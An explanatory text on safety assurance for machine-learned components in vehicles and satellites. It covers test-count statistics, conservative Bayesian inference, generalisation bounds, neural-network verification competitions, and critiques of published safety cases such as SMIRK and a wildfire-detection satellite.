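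A comparison can mislead if the baseline is trained for less time than the new method. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, one network scored 64.5% on artificial corruptions halfway through training and 70.7% at the end. Comparing a fully trained new method with a half-trained baseline could therefore show a gain of about six points even if the method had no effect.

The log should also include changes that failed. If a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, the best of them will look like an improvement by chance, just as the best of 20 equally good detectors did on the internal test data. A reviewer who sees all 20 can ask the team to retrain the model with the best change and new seeds, and the gain will probably disappear. Paterson and colleagues add that a team combining several techniques must show that each still works alongside the others, which means retraining the final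 model with each technique left out in turn.

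## Statistical bounds and formal proofs

A development log records how a team arrived at its model, but a safety case also needs evidence of how often that model fails. The team can test the model on a sample of inputs and use statistics to account for chance in the sampling. For some properties, the team can also prove that no input in a defined set causes a failure.

### Counting tests without a failure

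Suppose a detector fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate of at most p, the team needs n to be so large that a worse detector would rarely pass them all. If the team accepts an error probability of a, it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = a:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

For a success rate of 95% at 95% confidence, p and a are both 0.05. The formula gives 58.4, so the detector must pass 59 tests. At the same confidence, n is roughly 3/p when p is small, so for a failure rate of one in a million the detector must pass about 3 million tests.

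The 95% confidence describes the test procedure. A detector that fails 5% of the time would pass all 59 tests only about once in 20 attempts. This does not mean a passing detector has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

The stop-sign detector's operating conditions formed 1,728 combinations, or cells. Testing each cell with 59 images takes 101,952 images, and the detector must get every one right. Passing gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, but only for each cell separately. If the detector missed 5% of signs in every cell, about 84 cells would still pass by chance. For 95% confidence in all the cells at once, the team can divide a, the allowed 5% chance of error, by 1,728, which raises the requirement to 204 images per cell and 352,512 in total.

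A good detector would often fail this test too. With a miss rate of 1%, it has only a 55% chance of no misses in 59 images, so it would fail in about 770 cells. The team can allow one miss per cell if it uses 93 images instead of 59, but it must choose that rule before seeing the results.

### Video frames and reused test sets

A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 60 frames in two seconds, and they may all show the same sign. If a sticker on that sign confuses the detector, it may fail in all of them. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent frames the data are equivalent to. If the data contain m frames of each sign, and ρ is the correlation between results on frames of the same sign, then n frames count as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A car approaching at 50 km/h captured 173 frames of a sign in the last 80 metres. With a correlation of 0.5,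 those frames count as about two independent tests. Counting signs instead of frames is safer, but signs on one street on one evening may still share a cause of failure, such as low sun.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the same idea to a monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. They count each decision as one test, however many camera samples went into it, and include only decisions made by one software version in one narrow set of conditions. They still regard the tests as approximately independent at best, because one decision affects the next.

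Their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions contains two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. The missed interventions are 0.004% of all decisions, but if only 500 decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed 0.4% of those. Unnecessary interventions are hard to count because when the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

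The formula also assumes a single attempt. A detector that misses 5% of signs has about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests. If the team makes a change that doesn't improve the detector after each failed attempt and tests again on 59 new images, it has about a 50% chance of passing within 14 attempts. Reusing the old images is worse, because developers who have seen the failures can fix only those failures. A team that plans for up to 14 attempts can divide a by 14, which raises the requirement to 110 new images per attempt.

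### Very low failure rates

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

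Using two channels reduces the testing needed only if engineers can assume that the channels fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify that assumption at such low rates. If each channel fails once in about 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each channel separately takes only about 95,000 hours. But to check independence, engineers would have to measure how often both channels fail together, which takes as much testing as before. The objection is at least as strong for learned components, since two detectors trained on similar data may miss the same pedestrian.

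Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death comes from the same calculation. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A large fleet in service may cover such distances, but a developer deciding on a first deployment does not have one.

### Adding evidence from development

These calculations leave out what the developers learned before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) argue that including this knowledge could bring substantial advantages if the design gives strong reasons to expect the vehicle to be safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also combines road tests with evidence from design and verification. Both papers use conservative Bayesian inference.

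In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and then updates these probabilities with the test results. Few assessors could justify such a detailed starting point. With the conservative method, they state only a partial belief, such as a confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than some very low value q. They then consider every set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and use the one least favourable to their claim. In a simple version, after n tests without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is no lower than

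c(1 − q)ⁿ / [c(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, the detector's failure rate is either exactly q or just above p. The table shows how many tests a team needs for 95% confidence in a failure rate of one in a million, if q is one in 10 million.

| Confidence c before testing | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
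| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence considerably reduces the number of tests needed, since the team needed 3 million without any. But a team that starts with 95% confidence needs no tests. The method is conservative about everything except c, which the assessor supplies.

The earlier stages of development do not produce a trustworthy value for c. Experts who rated the same pod collision under ISO 26262 gave ratings three safety levels apart, and experiments on training methods measure differences of a few percentage points, not failure rates of one in 10 million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* states that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance, and concludes that road tests therefore matter more. The loss of those methods also makes a high value of c harder to defend.

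The result is also sensitive to a single failure. If the team that started with 90% confidence sees one failure in its 830,000 tests, the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. The least favourable assumption is now that a good detector would never fail, and under that assumption the failure rules out that this detector is good. The assessor can avoid this by assuming that no real detector fails less often than, say, once in 100 million tests, but the confidence is then about 17%, still far below 95%.

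Salako and Muhammad also found that logs showing when a monitor failed but not how can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors interpret the failures pessimistically. They also describe work that carries evidence over from one software version to the next by assuming that the change was an improvement. This is a strong assumption for a retrained network, which may improve on average but become worse at detecting children.

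Prior evidence is useful when the team can defend it and the target is modest, but it doesn't remove Butler and Finelli's limit. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a team that was already 90% confident the true rate was ten times lower would still need about 830 million hours of testing.

### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a model's error rate on a sample and its error rate on new data from the same source. For one fixed model and n independent held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

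t = √( ln(2/a) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is t = √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a classifier gets 3% of the examples wrong, its true error rate is between about 1.6% and 4.4%. The bound holds however many parameters the model has, provided that the examples weren't used to train or choose it.

The margin is wide because the inequality doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. If the model makes no errors on the 10,000 examples, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its error rate. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore poorly suited to very low failure rates. Shrinking its margin to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion examples.

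The bound does not apply to the training data, because training chooses the parameters to suit those examples. One way around this is a bound that holds for every model training could have produced. With M possible models, the margin becomes

t = √( (ln M + ln(2/a)) / 2n )

A small network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 416,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 288,000. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 380 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing it to 1.4 points would take about 780 million examples. Theorists have found tighter bounds, for example by giving more weight to networks that compress well, but a team with 10,000 spare examples can get a good bound simply by keeping them out of training and testing the network on them.

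Both bounds fail under distribution shift. Suppose 5% of the situations the car meets in service have no counterpart in the test data. The model could fail in all of them, which would raise its error rate by as much as 5 percentage points. Testing on ten times as many examples would reduce the statistical margin from 1.4 points to 0.4 but would not reduce the 5 points.

### Proving a property of a network

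Formal verification checks whether a network's output meets a specified condition for every input in a specified set, including untested ones. A common property to verify is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel in a given image changes by more than ε.

A very small network shows how a tool can prove something about infinitely many inputs. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and an output y, and the car brakes if y is positive:

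- The first neuron computes max(0, x).
- The second neuron computes max(0, x − 1).
- The output is y = first − second + 0.5.

The property to prove is that the car brakes for every x from 0 to 2. Over that range, the first neuron's value is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1. The lower bound for y is therefore 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is too low because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, at x = 0, with the second's highest, at x = 2.

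The tool can solve this by splitting the range at x = 1. From 0 to 1, the second neuron's value is 0, so y is at least 0.5. From 1 to 2, the first neuron's value is at least 1 and the second's is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. This proves that the car always brakes.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks because each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most of these splits by bounding neurons with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some information about how their values rise and fall together.

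### Certified training

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work better. Adversarial training relies on the worst change a search happens to find. In certified training, the loss instead includes an upper bound on the harm that any permitted change could do. For the small network above, this would penalise the lower bound of −0.5 until it rose above zero, so the tool would no longer need to split the range.

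Certified training lowers accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six image classifiers trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no permitted change alters the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. When the limit was 8, the corresponding network had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

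Even these networks are hard to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds for each property, the strongest tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties. For a wider network with the smaller limit, it certified 60.3% of images and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true share of robust images could be between 60.3% and 74.6%. These results don't show whether the wider network is less robust than the narrower one.

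Each certificate also covers only one image and small changes to it. The 66.0% comes from 10,000 test images, so as an estimate for new images it has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, and it may not hold under distribution shift. The same is true of any other score on that many images.

### What current tools can handle

The verification competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The table shows some 2026 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

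| Task | Networks | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 45 networks with 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs each | Limits on the advice given over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved and 47 disproved, out of 186 |
| Photograph classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | Same answer when between one and all 150,528 input values change | 18 of 18 proved |
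| Small-image classification | Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | Same answer when each pixel value changes by up to 1 in 255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Object detection | A reduced YOLO with images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still predicts the object | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic-sign recognition | Three networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly restricted to values of +1 and −1 | Same answer when pixel values change by up to a set limit | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |

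Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal verification could not yet handle networks of the size used in many industrial applications. The VGG16 result shows that size alone no longer rules out verification. The architecture and the property also matter, since the same tool failed on many properties of transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The traffic-sign results are a warning for the stop-sign team, because two of those three networks recognised more than 95% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any of them robust around any of the chosen images.

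The tools themselves can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, which the organisers can check by running the network. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for the winner. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples. ACT also gave 10 incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

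The network that a tool verifies also differs from the one that runs in the car. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at every step. When the network's output is close to the limit set by a property, rounding can change whether the property holds. A team that stores the parameters at lower precision for the onboard computer therefore needs to verify that version.

### What a proof about fog covers

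A small change to every pixel has little to do with weather. In thick fog, pixel values change a great deal, but in a regular way. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze with one number, ε. If x is a pixel's original colour and C is the colour of the fog, the new colour is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour. An ordinary test checks one value of ε, whereas a proof covers every value from 0 up to a limit. DeepCert searches for the highest limit at which the network still gives the right answer.

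The researchers applied formal proofs to two small speed-sign classifiers, with accuracies of 82% and 85%, using 30 images of one type of sign. For all 30 images, the proofs confirmed the limits found by ordinary tests. The haze limits were more informative than the usual pixel limits. For one image, the two classifiers tolerated equally small arbitrary pixel changes, but one withstood haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

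The formula applies the same ε to the whole image, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility V is the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, a simple physical model gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V) for an object at distance d. With a visibility of 100 metres, ε is 0.45 for a sign 20 metres away and 0.91 for one 80 metres away.

Paterson and colleagues suggest using DeepCert for the stop-sign detector and give the example of a detector that meets its requirement up to ε = 0.5. They argue that this is enough if ε never exceeds 0.5 in normal operation. But the detector has to find signs from 80 metres away, and at that distance ε stays below 0.5 only if visibility is at least about 350 metres. In thicker fog, the result applies only once the car is closer to the sign.

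The formula also leaves out glare from headlights and water on the lens. A proof based on the formula is correct for the images the formula describes, but the team must still show that real fog produces similar images. AMLAS explicitly requires developers to justify that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement and that the formal model represents the network and its environment well enough.

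A network can also be robust for a bad reason. In ordinary tests of two larger DeepCert classifiers, haze had almost no effect on how they classified one type of speed sign, because both assigned a solid block of fog colour to that class. A proof of robustness up to ε = 1 might succeed for such a sign, but it would not reveal that the classifier reports a speed limit even when the image shows only fog.

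Some researchers replace the formula with a learned image generator. In one competition benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark puts a generator in front of the network, so the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The best tools settled all 60 properties. These results cover only the images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet taxiway if the generator never learned to produce images of one.

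### Proofs about whole systems

Car makers need to know whether the car stops as well as whether its classifier is stable. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions into a probability for a whole system. Engineers write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions.

Their main example is an automatic emergency braking system that measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If two readings are within a metre of the true distance, for instance, the median must be too, whatever the third reading is. The researchers proved a result of this kind in Lean, a language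 in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

Both sensor guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool needed no tests there and could run all its tests on the other 65%. It then combined the results using the conservative rule that if one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes. Without the sensor guarantees, this lower bound was 91.55%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

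The braking result still allows a failure in about one scene in 18. It also depends on untested assumptions, including the sensor guarantees and a 99% probability that the brakes slow the car as expected. If the sensor guarantees failed in 5% of the scenes where they should apply, the bound could drop by a further 1.75 percentage points. The method also assumes that all the evidence is independent, and its guarantees apply only to the simulated system.

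The most serious limitation is how the researchers modelled the camera, the only learned component in the example. They treated its output as the true distance plus a little random noise. A real camera system might fail to see a white lorry against a bright sky, but the modelled one can't fail in that way, so the result provides almost no information about the risk from using a learned component.

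Proofs are getting quicker to write. The researchers took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checked both. Finding out how a real camera errs still takes a lot of work. The team would have to compare the camera's readings with true distances on real roads in each relevant condition, and would again need at least 59 independent encounters per condition to support a success rate of 95%.

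## Published safety cases for learned components

A few teams have published safety cases for learned components in enough detail for readers to compare the results with the requirements. In several places the results don't match the requirements, even where the team concluded that they did.

### SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, and it exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Swedish researchers and companies built it. Borg and colleagues published the code, 185 GB of data and a safety case based on the 34 items that AMLAS requires. They believe theirs is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent it.

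A radar detects objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second learned model, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few rules then test whether the object is plausible, for example by rejecting a pedestrian who appears to be in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

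The team deliberately limited the operating domain to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a car speed of up to 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The data came from scripted simulations. Eight simulated people each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, each crossed the road in 20. The detector was trained on three adults and a cylinder. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which had appeared in development. The people were therefore strictly separated, but every image shows the same kind of road.

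Two of the data requirements look unmet. The first is fair representation by age. Children make up 12.5% of the whole dataset, roughly their share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but the development data has no children. The second is that the data include people at every pace from standing still to running, but everyone in the scripts moves at 1 to 4 m/s. The team supports its claim about pace with the variety of box shapes in the images, which can't show that anyone stood still.

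The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

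Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement with the anomaly detector switched on. Their results table allows repeated misses in 3% of sequences, but the written requirement is that 99% of sequences pass, which allows only 1%. By the written requirements, SMIRK fails with or without the anomaly detector, because the pedestrian detector alone reports too many false pedestrians and adding the anomaly detector causes too many repeated misses.

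### The cost of rejecting unfamiliar inputs

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK rejects anything with a large rebuilding error. The detector rejected all the plain shapes, but it also rejected people, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. On the internal test data, the number had risen only from 173 to 193, so the developers had little warning.

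Results for each person show where the extra misses came from.

| Verification data, all distances | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Anyone at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group but show that SMIRK still meets its requirements for them. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. The construction worker is a bigger problem. The anomaly detector added 2,546 missed images of him, and the totals by distance imply that all of them were within 50 metres. Every person acted out the same scenarios, so about a third of the images at that range should show him. That puts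 his miss rate above 8%, over the 7% limit, although the average for all three people is 3.2%. His rate is probably higher because his work clothes look unlike anything in the training data.

This matters more because once SMIRK has rejected an object in one frame, it ignores that object in all later frames and leaves the braking to the driver. The team accepted more missed pedestrians partly because a driver can still brake for a person the system missed, but can do nothing about a car that brakes for no reason. That argument is reasonable if the driver is paying attention.

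The team then tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations. Six pedestrians and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, so the 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, although the team says they do. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, which started at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s. This counted as a pass because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. In another test that passed, the car hit a pedestrian at 3.1 m/s.

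Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulator contains only what somebody has put there, so the detector has encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. All the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off below 10 metres. The companies didn't want their names attached to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of who contributed what. As a result, readers can't tell who would be accountable for a particular claim.

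### A vehicle trained by reinforcement learning

AMLAS assumes that developers can collect their data before training, but in reinforcement learning the policy's actions determine what data it receives next. AMLAS-RL, an adaptation that researchers at York describe in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore replaces the three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that the developers don't see. The four data headings still apply, but mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and produce sensor readings like those of the real machine (relevance). The training plan must make the policy explore enough different situations (balance).

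The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The area contains one obstacle and several unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The developers rewarded the policy for getting closer to the goal and penalised it by 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. The penalty for a collision is therefore the same as for 100 time steps in an unsafe zone, and the paper does not connect that ratio to the hazard analysis. With constrained reinforcement learning, the developers could have set a limit on time in the zones directly.

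The policy passed 1,000 internal test missions. The verification team then ran 500 missions with random positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs and analysed it with model-checking software.

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
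| Average time steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions that end in a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the paper advises going back to the data stage instead of deploying it. The vehicle would have passed if it had been tested only on the random missions, which shows the value of targeted tests.

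The results are weaker evidence than the verdicts suggest, though. With 304 successes in 500 missions, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 57%, so the random tests don't establish that the rate is at least 60%. The 144 successes in 250 missions near the obstacle don't establish that the rate there is below 60% either, since it could be as high as 64%. The requirement limits each stay in an unsafe zone to 20 steps, but the team checked the average across missions. If the vehicle spent 62 steps in the zones in a quarter of missions and none in the rest, the average would still be 15.5.

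The formulas for the model checker contain a more basic mistake. The paper defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas require a probability of at least 60% for state 2 and at most 10% for state 3, which literally means the vehicle must crash on most missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results fit the intended meaning, but it shows why somebody has to compare a formal property with the sentence it came from.

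### A satellite that looks for wildfires

The ACTIONS project designed a group of eight small satellites to detect wildfires. An onboard neural network marks the burning pixels in each image, and the satellite sends a short text alert instead of waiting to transmit the whole picture. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) present the safety case in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. Two of them work at York, which developed AMLAS, and two at Craft Prospect, a space company in Glasgow.

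The fire-detection network's targets come mainly from FIRMS, NASA's existing fire service. The network must find 95% of fires above a set intensity, raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, and locate each fire to within six pixels (180 metres).

The fire-detection network was trained on 2018 images of South America, labelled by software that the team knew sometimes mistook hot surfaces in cities for fires. People from another organisation then chose verification images from five other regions, with Tokyo representing urban land. The network failed on every urban image, reporting many fires that weren't there, and on only one other image, where it put the fire in the wrong place. The team responded by recording that the network is unsuitable for urban areas. That is honest, but it protects nobody unless someone also filters out alerts from towns in Oregon, where the team planned to use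 the network.

The verification images include no fires between 30 and 100 metres across, although the requirements cover fires from 30 metres up. The verifiers chose only fires over 100 metres or under 30 metres, and the smaller ones are out of scope.

The internal test also used a loose criterion for false alarms, counting one only if the overlap between the true and predicted non-fire areas fell below 99%. In a 48 × 48 pixel tile with no fire, the network could mark 23 pixels as burning without failing, even though nine pixels are enough for a large fire by the team's own definition. The internal result of zero false alarms in 1,000 tiles is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

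Finally, the team tested the network on simulated satellite passes over Oregon, using hardware like the satellite's. NASA's detections came from different times of day, so people judged the results by eye at three levels of strictness.

| Judgement | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Publishing all three was a good decision because it shows how much the result depends on who is judging. But Hawkins and colleagues say the critical count "marginally missed" the limit of 52, when it is nearly double that. They also compare a count from test passes with a limit for a whole month. If one pass produced 27 false alarms, a second like it would exceed the limit. The limit is the average number of false alarms that FIRMS raises across the entire United States, among about 5,000 detections, but the team applied it to one state.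 About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with nearly 3% of the new network's under the moderate judgement.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The data problem is much easier for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its networks imitate a very large table of advice that engineers had already calculated, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can compare the networks with the table at every entry. MLEAP, a research project for the European aviation regulator EASA, studied ACAS Xu along with the use of machine learning to transcribe air traffic control speech and to inspect aircraft for damage.

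Formal proofs are useful for the remaining question of how the network behaves between the table's entries. In the verification competition, research versions of these networks failed some of the properties tested. For each failed property, a safety case would have to show what stops the bad advice from reaching the pilot or autopilot. It would also need separate evidence that the table is right, since a network that copies the table perfectly will also copy its mistakes.

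### What counted as enough data

The teams had very different ideas of sufficient data.

| Case | Why the team considered the data sufficient | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Scripts varied speed, direction and distance systematically | Children in training, people standing still, ordinary roadside objects |
| AMLAS-RL | Random positions, with progress tracked during training | Enough experience of starting near the obstacle |
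| ACTIONS | A review against ten data requirements | Reliable urban labels, mid-sized fires in verification |
| ACAS Xu | A table gives the intended advice | Evidence that the table itself is right |

None of the first three teams calculated how much data it would need to demonstrate its target failure rate. The reinforcement learning team chose 500 training episodes based on experience. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show only three people, so the sample size for testing whether SMIRK recognises people it has never seen is closer to three than to 200,000. SMIRK exceeded the limit for misses on one of the three.

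### Driving models that follow instructions

Some newer driving systems use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images and written instructions and produce both driving commands and an explanation in words. A passenger can tell such a car to overtake or reverse, which creates a hazard that SMIRK did not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build safety cases for these systems and applies it to SimLingo, a camera-only system that drives in the CARLA simulator.

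They start with an ordinary hazard analysis, listing nine situations, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes and reversing, and considering what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They then add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. From these they develop two reusable argument patterns in GSN, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Developers fill in the details of their own system and look for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims.

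Both patterns are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first one. Refusing can also be dangerous, for example when a passenger shouts "stop" because she has seen a child the camera missed. Suppose passengers give 10,000 instructions, ten of them dangerous, and the car rejects 99% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. About 200 of its 210 refusals would be mistakes, and passengers might soon start looking for a way around the refusals.

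Yu and colleagues recognise that the same instruction can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. But most of their nine situations are manoeuvres, and "overtaking" covers both an empty road and a blind bend. They don't measure how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions or accepts safe ones, so for now the patterns only show what evidence a developer would need.

### Models pretrained on other people's data

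SMIRK's developers trained its detector from scratch, so they could list every image that had influenced it. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model that others had already trained on a huge collection of images and text. Yu and colleagues set no requirements for that data, and it is hard to see how they could. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what such models can do only after training them. They add that a supplier may update a model in ways the user does not control, so the version in service may no longer be the one in the safety case.

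A team can still write a data specification for the data it adds, such as requiring fine-tuning images to come from the right camera and cover the whole operating domain. But this doesn't control what the model learned earlier. A model might have learned from American text that cars may turn right at a red light, and fine-tuning on a few thousand British drives might not correct this.

One answer is to specify behaviour instead of training data. Lee and colleagues propose making claims about what a finished model can and cannot do, supporting them with evaluations, and comparing the model with an existing system when there is no agreed correct answer. They acknowledge that the existing system may never have been certified. The wildfire case shows another risk, since a comparison means little if different things are counted for each system. Lee and colleagues also propose linking the safety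 case to live measurements, so that it changes when the model does.

A stricter way to handle updates is to keep a fixed copy of the model and repeat the verification before installing any other version. A team can do this if it holds the model's parameters itself, but not if it rents access to a model on a supplier's computers.

Pretraining also makes leakage harder to rule out. The simplest protection is to record new verification drives after the supplier has finished training, so that their images can't have been in the training data.

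These measures can support a claim that the team knows what it added and how the finished model performed in its tests, but not that the training data covered the operating domain. For a pretrained model, most of the evidence that AMLAS expects from the data specification therefore has to come from verification, and a realistic number of tests can't demonstrate a very low failure rate.

### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

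Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Charles Haddon-Cave reached a similar conclusion in his 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

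The published cases contain the kind of mistakes this criticism predicts. SMIRK's results are judged against a looser limit on repeated misses than the requirement sets, and an average hides the poor result for the construction worker. The wildfire team calls 96 false alarms a marginal breach of a limit of 52. All three mistakes make the system look better, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes make it look worse. But these are only a few examples, and the swapped states in the AMLAS-RL formulas make the system look neither better nor worse.

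Having other people check the case clearly helps. The wildfire network's failure in cities was discovered because people outside the development team chose the images. In the SMIRK project, reviewers read the requirements separately, each from an assigned point of view, before meeting to compare their findings. They added a requirement that the detector recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, which it failed to do for the construction worker. A different company then led the verification and still concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement. Independent judgement seems harder to arrange than independent data. SMIRK's reviewers and verifiers all came from organisations in the project, so they had some interest in its success.

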